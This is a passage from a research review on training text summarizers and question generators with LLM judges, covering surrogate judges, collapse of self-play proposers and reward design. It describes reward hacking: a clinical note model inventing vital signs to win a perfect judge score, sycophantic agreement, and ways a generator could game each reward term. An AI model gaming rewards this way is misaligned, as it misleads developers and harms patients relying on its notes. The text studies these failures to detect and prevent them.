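Yao and colleagues trained no summarizer, however, and a summarizer that trains against fresh questions has to prepare for many of them at once. One of their tests on the customer-service conversations is closer to that situation. A model wrote ten questions that might come up later, and the researchers chose parts of the conversation to maximize

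F(S) = Σ w_q × [1 − Π (1 − p(u, q))]

The sum is over the questions, and the product is over the parts u in the selected set S. The term p(u, q) is the estimated probability that part u is necessary for question q, and w_q is the weight of question q. The known question had a weight of 0.5 and each guessed question 0.05. Once the selection covers a question well, more text about it adds little, so the remaining budget goes to other questions.

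Compared with serving the known question alone, this raised accuracy on the real later questions by 12.8 points and lowered it on the known question by 10.6. About half of the gain came from the model declining fewer questions. The result still supports the case for frozen generators, since text written for guessed questions helped with real ones. But an agent's later needs in a shop are quite predictable. On MultiRC, keeping the sentences that a model expected readers to be asked about was no better than deleting sentences at random.

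### Faults that training makes common

A developer could look for targeting by having experts read some summaries before training begins. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows why that may fail when a model is trained against a surrogate, a cheap judge that stands in for expensive human review. The judge can agree with experts on nearly everything the model normally writes but overrate a rare kind of bad output, which training then makes common.

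For the theory, Dandapanthula and colleagues treat training as a reweighting of the original model's outputs:

P_trained(x) ∝ P_original(x) × e^(β × reward of x)

Here β is the strength of the training. When β is 4, a text whose reward is one point higher than another's becomes about 55 times more likely relative to it. In one experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

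The remedy is to choose more carefully which outputs the experts label before the developer corrects the judge. The researchers prove that

loss from the corrected judge ≤ (β / 2) × coverage factor × remaining error

The remaining error is the variance of the difference between the corrected judge and the truth across the kinds of output that the experts label. The coverage factor is large when training could make some output much more common than it was among the labeled ones. It stays large if the experts label the original model's typical outputs, because the outputs that training will favor hardly appear among them.

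In a method called envelope sampling, the developer first trains a trial model against the uncorrected judge. The developer then draws outputs from the trial model, accepting those to which it assigns low probability more readily than the rest. Experts label the accepted outputs, and the developer corrects the judge and restarts training from the original model. In the trivia experiment, the error rate was above 33% with 256 labels on the original model's answers, but 2.1% with the same number of labels on answers chosen by envelope sampling.

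The clinical experiment is closer to summarization. A small model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored them for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented figures, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18.

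Dandapanthula and colleagues had GPT-5.6 label eight notes and rewrite the judge's instructions accordingly. In one version the eight notes came from the original model, and in the other from the envelope. After 128 training updates the results were:

| Notes from | Quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
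| Training on the judge corrected with ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Training on the judge corrected with envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The original judge gave its highest score to the worst notes. Eight ordinary notes are also unlikely to reveal the problem, because at a rate of 1.6% they would include one with three or more invented vital signs about 12% of the time. In a run against the uncorrected judge, 15 of 64 notes had this fault, and at that rate eight notes would include one about 88% of the time.

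In the run whose instructions the researchers published, both corrected judges had rules against invented vital signs. The judge based on ordinary notes only capped or reduced the score for that section, while the judge based on envelope notes set it to zero. The exact rates are uncertain because the experiment used 16 test conversations and three training runs per version, with a language model standing in for physicians throughout.

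The experiment doesn't measure omissions, because the fault was invention and the judge was a list of criteria instead of a question generator. But the same reasoning should apply to omissions. An untrained summarizer may mention drug allergies in nearly every summary, so doctors who read a sample would find nothing wrong. The omission becomes common only after the summarizer learns in training that mentioning allergies rarely earns points. A developer could therefore train a trial summarizer against the question generator, have doctors read its summaries, add questions about whatever has disappeared, and then train the real summarizer from the start. The extra acceptance step may not be necessary, since Dandapanthula and colleagues found that labeling the trial model's ordinary outputs also worked in both of these experiments. The step did matter in simulations where the judge overrated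 several rare faults by different amounts.

Stricter marking wouldn't solve the problem, because it affects only the questions that someone asks. In an experiment reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models against one LLM judge, which scored answers with a rubric, and tested them with three judges from other model families. A stronger training judge awarded fewer undeserved points. But where the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts even when the training judge was strong.

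### Two replies to the sceptics

Supporters of a frozen generator can accept the derivation but deny that it reveals a fault. Every summarizer has to favor some content, and favoring what the generator's questions cover is harmless if readers want the same things. The match doesn't have to be exact. In the hip example, a generator with 25% of its questions about the allergy, 30% about the blood thinner and 35% about the broken hip would have the wrong proportions but still lead to exactly the summary the doctor needs. Adding a description of the readers and the decisions they face to the generator's input could move its questions in that direction.

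This reply turns the dispute into a testable question about how well generators match readers. The weak correlations with expert ratings are a reason not to assume a good match, but the customer-service result shows that one is possible. The match also needs to be good near the cutoff, where the budget forces the summarizer to choose between two facts. For example, a generator can agree with readers about the diagnosis, which any summary would include, and still lead the summarizer to drop the allergy.

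Supporters of a co-trained generator instead answer that the derivation treats the probabilities as fixed. If the summarizer drops the allergy, a generator rewarded for exposing omissions will ask about it more often. Suppose the allergy's share rises from 2% to 40% and the other shares shrink in proportion. The best summary now contains the allergy, the broken hip and the operation. In *RLAC*, a frozen critic became less accurate as the writer trained, while an updated one stayed more accurate, which suggests that such shifts in the questions are useful.

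In this example, however, the summarizer has made room for the allergy by dropping the blood thinner, which the doctor also needs. If the generator keeps adjusting without seeing individual summaries, its best strategy is to ask about all five facts equally often, because then no choice of three facts scores above 0.6. The summarizer's best response is to choose three facts at random, so it includes the allergy in three summaries out of five. That is better than never including it, but the summarizer includes the follow-up date just as often. Training the generator removes a predictable gap, but without a measure of importance, the summarizer has no reason to prefer the allergy.

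### The cross-generator test

Scores from the question generator used in training can't show whether the summarizer is anticipating its questions, even on new documents, because the generator has the same habits there. Jeong and colleagues' results show that question scores can improve without the notes becoming more useful. Their version trained only on the information rewards did much better on the questions than prompting alone, but GPT-4.1 judged its notes more useful in only 47.0% of comparisons between the two.

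A more decisive experiment would train a summarizer against one generator and then test it with several others. The answerer, the marking rule and the token budget would stay the same throughout. The test questions would share progressively less with those used in training:

| Test questions | What they share with the training questions |
|---|---|
| New ones from the training generator | The model and the prompt |
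| The same model with different prompts | The model's preferences |
| A model from another family | Preferences common to LLMs |
| Independent human questions | Only what people and the generator both consider important |

Some sets will be harder than others, so the raw scores aren't comparable. One correction is to measure how far a summary takes the answerer from knowing nothing to having the whole source:

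adjusted score = (score with summary − score with nothing) / (score with full source − score with nothing)

The main result would be the gain in this adjusted score on human questions, divided by the gain on the training generator's questions. If training raises the score on human questions from 0.40 to 0.44 and the score on the generator's questions from 0.50 to 0.70, the ratio is 0.2, and most of the improvement is specific to the generator. A ratio near 1 would be strong evidence against the sceptics. A negative ratio would mean that the summarizer had replaced content that people wanted with content that the generator asked about. Success on questions from another model family would be weaker evidence than success on human questions, because different families seem to have similar preferences.

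A gain on human questions could also come from tighter wording rather than a better choice of facts. Yao and colleagues tested a compressor that ignores the questions and mostly deletes minor words such as articles and prepositions. It beat random deletion by 12.1 points on the hidden MultiRC questions. The experiment should therefore count the facts in each summary. If the trained summaries contain a fifth more facts and answer a fifth more human questions, the summarizer may have learned only to write more densely.

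The researchers should measure all four scores throughout training. Yang and colleagues did this with two judges when they tested dropping parts of a rubric, and looked for the point where the judges' scores began to diverge. A constant gap could just mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing gap suggests the model is exploiting one of them. With questions, the warning sign would be a training score that keeps rising after the human score has stopped.

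Planting a known habit in a question generator would show whether the test can detect targeting at all. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives an LLM judge known biases and tracks how models exploit them during training. Researchers could likewise instruct one generator never to ask about allergies. If allergies disappear from the summaries while the training score rises, and answers to the human questions reveal the omission, the method works. They could then compare fixed questions, a frozen generator and a co-trained one without the planted habit, using the same number of questions per visit.

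The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Jeong and colleagues used 338 papers with five questions each, and their scores had standard errors of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a test of that size could barely detect a five-point gap between the gain on the generator's questions and the gain on human ones.

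## Whether trained generators narrow to a few kinds of question

A co-trained generator can fill a frozen generator's gaps only if it keeps asking about different kinds of fact. Reward training works against this, because once one kind of question reliably gets a high reward, each update makes the generator more likely to ask that kind again, and the other kinds become rare. Researchers call this collapse.

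### How one kind of question takes over

Take a generator that asks about four kinds of fact in hospital records: dates, doses, allergies and test results. At first it asks about each a quarter of the time. Questions about dates expose an omission 60% of the time, and the other three kinds do so 50% of the time. In a simplified version of training, each update changes the shares by this rule and then rescales them to add up to 100%:

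new share ∝ old share × e^(win rate)

| Updates | Share of questions about dates | Share for each other kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| 30 | 87% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 98% | 0.7% |

A ten-point advantage is enough to nearly eliminate three kinds of question that work half the time. If the generator asks five questions per visit, the chance that at least one is about a dose falls from 76% to about 3%.

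A generator can narrow by chance, even when no kind of question has a real advantage. It learns only from the questions it happens to sample, so a common kind is reinforced more than a rare kind that wins equally often. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer loop. If the generator asks about doses ten times as often as about allergies, and both win at the same rate, dose questions supply ten times as many rewarded examples and become even more common.

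Many training methods, including Jeong and colleagues', penalize the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. With a penalty of strength τ, the shares settle at the values given by Dandapanthula and colleagues' reweighting formula, with 1/τ as the strength of training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a penalty keeps every option's share above zero, though a share can still be tiny. In the example, a τ of 0.1 keeps the share of questions about dates at 47.5%, while a τ of 0.01 leaves each of the other kinds with about one question in 22,000. Three of the self-play experiments described below set the penalty's strength at 0.01, 0.001 and zero, but they also rescale their rewards, so the comparison is rough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward narrowing to the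 goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

The example also holds the win rates fixed. A real summarizer would respond by including more dates, which would give the generator an incentive to ask other kinds of question. Collapse does lasting harm when the dominant kind keeps winning anyway, or when the generator has almost stopped asking the other kinds.

### A mathematics generator that narrowed after one round

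The most detailed measurements come from self-play in mathematics, where one model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, tries to solve them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, a version in which both models start as copies of the same LLM and take turns training.

The proposer goes first. For each new problem, the solver makes ten attempts with its weights fixed. If a is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer earns

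reward = min(a, 1 − a) if a is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise

This favors problems of moderate difficulty. The proposer then writes a large set of problems, and the solver trains on those in the same difficulty range. R-Zero also penalizes the proposer for writing similarly worded problems within a batch.

Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all the narrowing over five rounds happened between the first and the second. By the second round, an estimate of the number of distinct question types had stopped rising, and so had the unpredictability of the proposer's word choices. The problems also became too easy. The solver's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter ones, leaving both well above the 0.7 limit.

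Two measures that a developer might well rely on stayed flat throughout and so gave no warning: the overlap in wording among questions, and the share of questions that differed clearly from those of earlier rounds.

By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's problems fell within the band. This proposer had narrowed without becoming good at earning its reward. The arithmetic above doesn't explain this, because it assumes that the questions a proposer asks most often are the ones that earn reward.

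### Blocking part of the vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues tested a remedy called vocabulary dropout. For each batch, it blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary, except for a few that the required format needs. The blocked set changes with each batch, so the proposer can't depend on a fixed phrase or switch permanently to one substitute.

With 25% of tokens blocked at any time, the larger proposer used 2,868 different tokens overall, compared with 1,881 without blocking. Its problems also had more steps. In one problem from the ordinary proposer, five trays hold 12 cookies each, and the solver must find how many batches a baker needs to make 60. In one from the masked proposer, half of 120 items are sugar cookies, four-fifths of the rest are oat cakes, and the solver must find how many granola bars are left.

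The solvers' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, over three runs, was:

| Model size | Before training | Ordinary proposer | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 38.9% | 39.4% | 41.1% | 43.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 30.1% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 36.5% |

The larger solver gained almost nothing from the ordinary proposer and 4.9 points from the most heavily masked one. The smaller solver did slightly better with light masking and worse with heavy masking, perhaps because a small model can't find good substitutes for so many missing words. The smaller solver still gained more than eight points from the ordinary proposer, so training on a narrow set of problems can still help a good deal.

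The 4.4-point gap between 43.8% and 39.4% calls for some caution because more than four-fifths of it comes from three short competition tests, on which scores vary a lot from run to run. On MATH500, a longer test, the solver did slightly worse with masking (68.1%) than without it (69.9%). Two other methods, which keep the proposer's token choices unpredictable, raised the larger solver's average to about 41.5% while leaving the mix of questions almost unchanged. Some of the benefit may therefore have little to do with variety.

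In a second experiment, Dineen and colleagues tested the problems apart from the rest of the loop. They took the fifth-round problems from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model reached 41.3% with the masked proposer's problems and 38.2% with the ordinary proposer's. The masked proposer probably supplied more problems as well as more varied ones, since in a similar check it had written 325 usable problems with correct answers, compared with the ordinary proposer's 163.

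Random masking would need changes before it could work on probe questions. A question about the patient's warfarin dose needs the word "warfarin". If that word takes three tokens and the mask blocks a random quarter of the vocabulary, all three remain available only 42% of the time. The developer could exempt every token that appears in the source, so that the mask changed the generator's wording without limiting its topics. But a generator that had narrowed to dates could then keep asking about dates in different words.

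### New wording for the same problem

Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-Diverse* how questions can look varied and still exercise the same skill. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and a puzzle about cars and wheels share few words, but a solver needs the same steps for both. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it treats them as different. It also compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat earlier questions in the next round without penalty.

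When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero, the share of new questions with an equivalent in earlier rounds rose from 71% to 84%, according to GPT-4o, which compared new questions with their three closest predecessors. The wording penalty fell steadily during the run, which alone would have suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. Some increase in equivalent questions is expected because a growing archive offers more chances of a match. But with Li and colleagues' changes, the share fell from 59% to 53% while the archive grew in the same way.

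Their method first has a code-writing model turn each question into a short program, with neutral variable names in place of the chickens and cars. A second model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. The trainer keeps the lists from earlier rounds and subtracts a penalty from the proposer's reward:

penalty = ½ × [highest similarity to an earlier question − t₁]₊ + ½ × [average similarity to all earlier questions − t₂]₊

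Each bracket counts as zero when its similarity is below its threshold, t₁ or t₂. The first half discourages copies of a particular question, and the second discourages new questions in an area the proposer has already covered heavily, even if none of them closely matches an earlier one.

With 4-billion-parameter models, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 52.6% over five rounds. Ordinary R-Zero peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, close to where it started. Removing the penalty for repeating earlier questions lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and comparing questions by wording instead of by program lowered it by 2.1. Both kinds of repetition seem to matter, and penalizing repeats of earlier questions helped somewhat more than comparing questions by program.

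For summaries, the counterpart of a skill is the fact that a question tests. "When is her next X-ray?", "How soon should she have her chest checked again?" and "What should happen six weeks from now?" are all answered by the same sentence in the source. A developer could match each question to the source sentence that answers it and count how many questions share a sentence. This is easier than translating mathematics into code, because the sentence is already in the document.

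### Trained and frozen proposers compared

Fewer studies directly compare trained and frozen proposers, and most of them don't measure how varied the questions are. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) analyzed a system in which one model both writes and solves programming tasks. They tracked the model's entropy, the average unpredictability of its next token. Entropy fell during training, but in a 3-billion-parameter model it stayed higher when the model received no updates for its work as proposer. Chae and colleagues think this is because training both roles puts twice the pressure on the same weights.

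That result gives only limited support for a frozen generator. The proposer wasn't fully frozen, because one model played both parts and updates to the solver could still change how it wrote tasks. Entropy can also overstate or understate the variety of questions. For example, a generator that always asks "What happened on this date?" and picks the date at random has high entropy but only one kind of question. In the ordinary runs, entropy was also higher when the model was writing tasks than when it was solving them, which is not what one would expect if the proposer collapsed first.

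*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against narrowing. Chen and colleagues trained a proposer to write arithmetic problems one at a time, rewarding problems on which the solver's attempts partly agreed. Early in training it wrote 563 + 247 − 189. Twenty steps later it wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which adds division, brackets and a power. For comparison, they had the model write 6,400 problems before training, 16 per call, with instructions to range from easy to hard. In a plot of the two sets, the problems written during training were much more spread out. The solver also learned less from the set written in advance.

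Training the proposer may not be the reason, because the two sets also differed in their instructions and in how many problems the model wrote per call. In the cartridge experiments described earlier, Hardalov and colleagues got better results by writing 20 questions at once, but their model had a document containing many different facts. A model with no source may produce 16 similar problems.

In another test, Chen and colleagues did compare different training schedules for the proposer. The table shows the solver's accuracy:

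| Proposer updated | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |
| Every 10 steps | 95.1% | 54.6% | 32.4% |
| Never | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |

On all three tasks, updating the proposer every five steps gave better results than never updating it, but on two of them, updating it every ten steps gave worse results than never updating it. With only three runs per setting, this is modest evidence for training the proposer.

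Other studies found a clearer benefit from training the proposer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, trained separate models to write and solve mathematics problems. Freezing the proposer lowered the solver's average accuracy by 1.1 to 4.4 points across all six model sizes. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), removing the proposer's training lowered average accuracy from 81.6% to 75.1%. These figures measure how much the solver learned. A solver can learn more from problems matched to its level, even if those problems become less varied. This advantage doesn't apply to a probe generator, because its purpose is to find out what the summary lacks.

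### Whether a source text keeps questions varied

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the topics of the problems, with and without outside text. Their proposer normally receives a passage from a large collection of mathematical writing and uses it to write a problem and its answer. Its reward is

reward = 1.1 − (share of attempts solved) + 0.2 × (share of the last 100 problems that differ in wording)

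The reward drops to zero if the solver succeeds in 20% of attempts or fewer, or if the problem repeats too many recent ones.

GPT-5-mini sorted samples from the first 200 training steps into areas of mathematics. When the proposer had passages, its problems covered a wide range of areas throughout, and the mix changed little. Without passages, algebra, geometry and calculus dominated from the start, and training mainly replaced some of the calculus with algebra. The narrowness therefore seems to have come mostly from the model's tendencies before training. Some of the variety with passages came from copying, since the proposer took 40% to 49% of its problems in the later samples straight from the passages.

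Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found the same dependence without any training. They asked several LLMs for 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct types each produced. The most varied model produced the equivalent of 12 types without examples and 29.1 when prompted with a whole set of human-written examples. A frozen generator can therefore be narrow from the start, so a fair test of collapse has to compare a trained generator with itself before training. *SPADE* (2026) uses this dependence by giving its task generator newly sampled human text in every round.

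A probe generator always works from a source, which should keep its topics varied from one document to the next, but it could still ask about the same few things within each document. *CasePlay* (2026) shows this in medicine. Its proposer reads one of 4,281 published case reports and writes multiple-choice questions for a solver that never sees the report. When the proposer could choose its own subject, 64.5% of its questions were about the diagnosis. With an earlier method that gives the proposer the whole report, the share of the text that the questions had drawn on grew at first but soon leveled off at 0.33.

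*CasePlay* counters this narrowing by assigning the subject of each question. Before training, the proposer lists up to four important points in each report, such as how a symptom developed or how the patient fared. During training, the system works through the list in order, so that repeated questions about a report start from different points. This raised coverage to 0.42 and gave a more even mix of question types. On seven benchmarks, the solver's average score was 66.2% with assigned points and 64.9% without them. Freezing the proposer lowered the score to 63.2%, so training it still helped when the assigned points kept the questions varied.

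Rotation also has a weakness, because the model writes the list. If its four points omit the change in warfarin dose, no later question has to address that change. Longer lists helped only a little. Coverage rose from 27% with one point per report to 43% with eight, but the solver did best with four, probably because longer lists include points that overlap or are too minor to support a good question.

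### What an omission-seeker would probably ask about

The proposers in these experiments mostly look for problems of medium difficulty. A generator that looks for omissions has a different reward and can read the summary, so it should narrow to different kinds of question. It would generate few questions about the diagnosis, for instance, because nearly every summary includes it.

Its easiest wins would come from facts that a document contains in large numbers. In an invented hospital record, the counts might be:

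| Kind of fact | In the record | In the summary | Chance that a random question finds an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Dates and times | 20 | 2 | 90% |
| Names of staff and wards | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Changes in medication | 4 | 2 | 50% |

If the generator starts with equal shares of each kind of question and follows the earlier rule, questions about medication fall from 25% to 0.6% after ten updates. The summarizer can't stop this by changing what it reports. If it doubled the number of test results it reports, random questions about them would still win 80% of the time, and the extra results would take up space needed for medication changes. Unless the validator checks importance, the reward favors the kinds of fact that a good summary mostly leaves out.

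Questions about dates, numbers and names also have short, definite answers, so the validator can easily confirm that they are missing. Position could matter too. If a summarizer draws mainly on the opening of a news story, questions about the last few paragraphs will nearly always succeed, so a collapsed generator might keep generating questions about the age of the last person quoted.

Access to the summary should help, since each summary has different gaps. But the incentive to use it is weak when a question about a random test result already wins 90% of the time, because reading the summary carefully could raise the win rate by at most ten percentage points.

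### Measuring collapse by fact type and position

Because measures of wording missed the collapse in R-Zero, a developer should classify what the questions are about. One way is to take 400 documents, draw one question about each, and record the type of fact it asks for and where in the source the answer appears. For a type with a 20% share, the standard error would be two percentage points. If p_i is the share of type i, the effective number of types is

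N = e^(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If five types are equally common, N is 5. If 80% of the questions concern dates and the other four types make up 5% each, N is 2.2. The same formula works for position if the developer divides each source into five equal parts, as Wang and colleagues did with film scripts.

A low N is sometimes appropriate. If the summarizer now includes everything important except doses, the generator should ask mostly about doses. The developer therefore also needs people to list the important omissions in a sample of summaries. If doses make up 20% of those omissions but only 2% of the questions, the generator asks about them too rarely, even if its questions are otherwise varied.

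Another test would show whether the generator's questions still depend on the summary. The developer could write two summaries of the hospital record from the start of this report, one that gives the X-ray date but omits the warfarin change, and one that does the reverse. The generator should produce a question about warfarin for the first summary and about the X-ray for the second. If it produces a question about the patient's blood pressure both times, it has learned a kind of question that wins regardless of what the summary contains.

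All these measurements should begin before the first update and continue after every round. In R-Zero, a developer who started measuring in the second round would have seen steady figures and mistaken the collapsed proposer for a normal one.

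## Whether the questions are fair and worth asking

A generator can ask about many kinds of fact and still ask bad questions. If it is rewarded for every question that can't be answered correctly from the summary, a question about something the record never mentions earns the same reward as one about the warfarin change. A developer can combine the three checks for omissions described earlier and a fourth check against guessing into a single reward.

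### Filters for a fair question

The hospital summary read: "Admitted with pneumonia. Rash on amoxicillin; discharged on doxycycline." Suppose an answerer tries each probe question ten times with the full record, ten times with only the summary and ten times with no text at all. Let s, m and n be the shares it gets right in those three conditions, and let w be the question's importance to the reader, from 0 to 1. A reward that pays only for fair questions about real omissions is

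reward = [s ≥ 0.9] × [n ≤ 0.1] × (1 − m) × w

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. With invented but plausible numbers, six questions would earn:

| Probe question | s (record) | n (no text) | m (summary) | w | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was her potassium level? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| What is her warfarin dose? | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| What kind of drug is warfarin? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
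| Which drug gave her a rash? | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| How old is she? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| What daily dose of warfarin did she go home on? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No summary could give a potassium level, because the record doesn't include one. The second question is ambiguous because her dose was 5 mg before the admission and 3 mg after it. Asking for the dose she went home on fixes that.

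The question about the kind of drug needs only general knowledge. But an answerer that may use only what the summary explicitly states, like the one in *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), would decline to answer, and the summary could then seem to omit something. The test with no text therefore has to let the answerer guess freely. The safeguards that Jeong and colleagues used against lucky guesses still apply when the answerer reads the summary.

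Some faults are easier to catch by reading the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a language model's developers removed training questions that referred to a missing table or passage, contradicted themselves, left out an assumption or had more than one reading. They also removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because the supplied answer was then more likely to be wrong. A developer testing summaries could run the same comparison with a strong and a weak answerer that both read the full record.

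Importance is harder to measure. QuestEval, an older summary metric, weights each question by its relevance to the source, according to *QFS-Composer* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues instead tell their question-writing model to avoid trivial details and rank its questions by importance. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote and answered the questions, the rank correlation between the share answered and human ratings of coverage was 0.26 on Reddit posts and 0.74 on patents. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.09 and 0.53, so telling a model to ask about what matters isn't enough on its own.

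### How Search Self-Play verified its questions

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, needed similar checks when they trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One LLM plays both roles. As proposer, it receives an answer, such as the name of a castle, searches for related facts and writes a question that leads to that answer. As solver, it searches for the answer. The solver makes five attempts at each question, and the proposer earns

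reward = 1 − share of attempts solved

Without a check, the proposer could win every time with a question whose supplied answer is wrong. Simple rules first discard questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the proposer wrote without searching. A model then tries to answer each remaining question using the documents the proposer found, without searching itself. The question counts only if this model gives the supplied answer.

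Nearly all the benefit of training depended on this check. Before training, the model averaged 48.2% on three sets of general questions and 36.5% on four sets of questions that require several steps. Training raised these averages to 58.5% and 38.2% with the check, but only to 49.5% and 36.7% without it.

Some bad questions still passed. If the proposer had found five biographies, it could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer among those five people but not among everyone on Wikipedia. Another question was just "Temptations singer". The expected answer was Otis Williams, but the soul group has had many singers, and one of the solver's attempts gave David Ruffin. Lu and colleagues reduced such cases by mixing four unrelated documents into the check, which raised the scores to 60.0% and 41.6%. With seven unrelated documents, the scores fell below those with none,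 because the extra text interfered with the checking model.

A probe generator could exploit the same weakness by asking "Which drug does the record mention last?" Only an answerer with the record will find the drug, but doctors don't need to know which one comes last. Shuffling the record's paragraphs before the check would remove questions about the order of the text. Mixing in other patients' records would be riskier, since a good question about "her" warfarin dose could then have several answers.

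With the check in place, training the proposer also helped. The average score over all seven sets was 41.5% before training, 44.2% after training only the solver role and 49.5% after training both. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon answered about 90% of the questions, and its scores on two separate benchmarks later declined. These results support training the generator alongside the solver, but both roles share the same weights here, so practice at proposing also teaches the model to search.

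### Penalties for invalid questions

In the main experiments, the proposer received zero reward for an invalid question. When Lu and colleagues instead applied a small penalty of −0.1, the proposer almost stopped producing valid questions. Training pushed it away from whatever it had just written, so its outputs became more random and even less likely to be valid.

Meanwhile, the solver's reward went up, which could easily have looked like progress. The trainer was filling the gaps with stored questions from earlier steps, so the solver was practicing on the same shrinking set. Reusing stored questions doesn't alone explain the collapse, because a run that reused them without the penalty still raised the average from 22.3% to 44.4% on an untuned version of the model.

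Other penalties have worked. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, studied R-Zero, the mathematics system in which one model writes problems for another. According to GPT-5.6, the share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had missing conditions, unclear definitions or contradictory assumptions. Li and colleagues first trained the solver to label flawed problems as invalid, then let nine of its responses vote on each new one. If u is the share that vote "invalid", the proposer's reward is

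½ − u, if u is above ½

and otherwise a reward for medium difficulty, provided that the problem isn't a variant of others in the batch. With this rule, the share of valid problems rose from 88.0% in the first round to between 94.5% and 97.5% from the fourth round on.

The difference may arise because the penalties give the proposer different information. A flat −0.1 makes the last output less likely without indicating a better one. Li and colleagues' penalty is smaller for a problem that narrowly fails than for one that fails badly. Their training method also compares each problem with the average of its group, so the least bad problem in a poor group becomes more likely. It may also matter that their proposer started with mostly valid problems. Neither experiment separates these explanations. *WIST* (2026), which trains on questions written from web pages, also combines a penalty for invalid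 questions with comparison within a group.

The safer default is to give the question generator no reward for an invalid question. The developer should track the share of valid questions separately from the summarizer's score, since the score can rise as the generator produces fewer valid questions.

Strict checks also reject good questions. By the tenth round, Li and colleagues' solver caught 86% of the invalid problems in a held-out test but, judging from their figures, accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. If a validator for summaries wrongly rejected questions about doses more often than others, the generator would learn to avoid asking about doses.

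### How a generator could game each term

The reward formula removes the obvious bad questions, but training would search for ones that satisfy each condition without serving its purpose.

The test with the full record, s, assumes the supplied answer is right. If the generator and the answerer are copies of one model, they may misread the record in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. A correct summary would then fail the question. Using an answerer from another company helps, and so does requiring the generator to quote the sentence that supports its answer.

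The limit on guessing, n, favors facts that are hard to predict, such as reference numbers and exact times. It also excludes some very important facts. If most biopsies of a certain kind are benign, an answerer can usually guess the result correctly, so the limit rules out the question even though a doctor needs the actual result to treat the patient. For a short list of facts that a reader must have, the developer could waive the limit and require the answerer to quote the words in the summary that support its answer.

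To lower m, the generator can write questions that the answerer gets wrong even though the summary contains the fact. Suppose the record uses the brand name Coumadin and the summary says "warfarin". A question about the patient's Coumadin dose is easy to answer from the record, where the name matches, and harder from the summary. The generator could also write a question about a weekly total that the record states but a reader of the summary would have to calculate. Using several answerers with good medical knowledge would reduce the first problem. For the second, the validator could check whether the summary contains enough to derive the answer.

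The importance score, w, usually comes from an LLM judge, and the question's wording can affect it. "Which detail is vital to preventing a fatal bleed?" sounds more important than "What is her warfarin dose?", though both have the same answer. The judge should therefore rate the fact in the record without seeing the question. The generator could also split one important fact into several questions, about the old dose, the new dose and the size of the change, and be rewarded for each. Giving only one reward per source sentence would stop that, and would also counter the narrowing of question types.

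### Whether the questions should be difficult

Most self-play systems in mathematics reward problems of medium difficulty, because a solver learns little from a problem it always or never solves. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), an environment for training and testing question writers, extends this idea by pairing one model, the asker, with two others of different ability. The asker tries four questions on both, reads summaries of their replies, then writes a final question that exactly one of them should get right.

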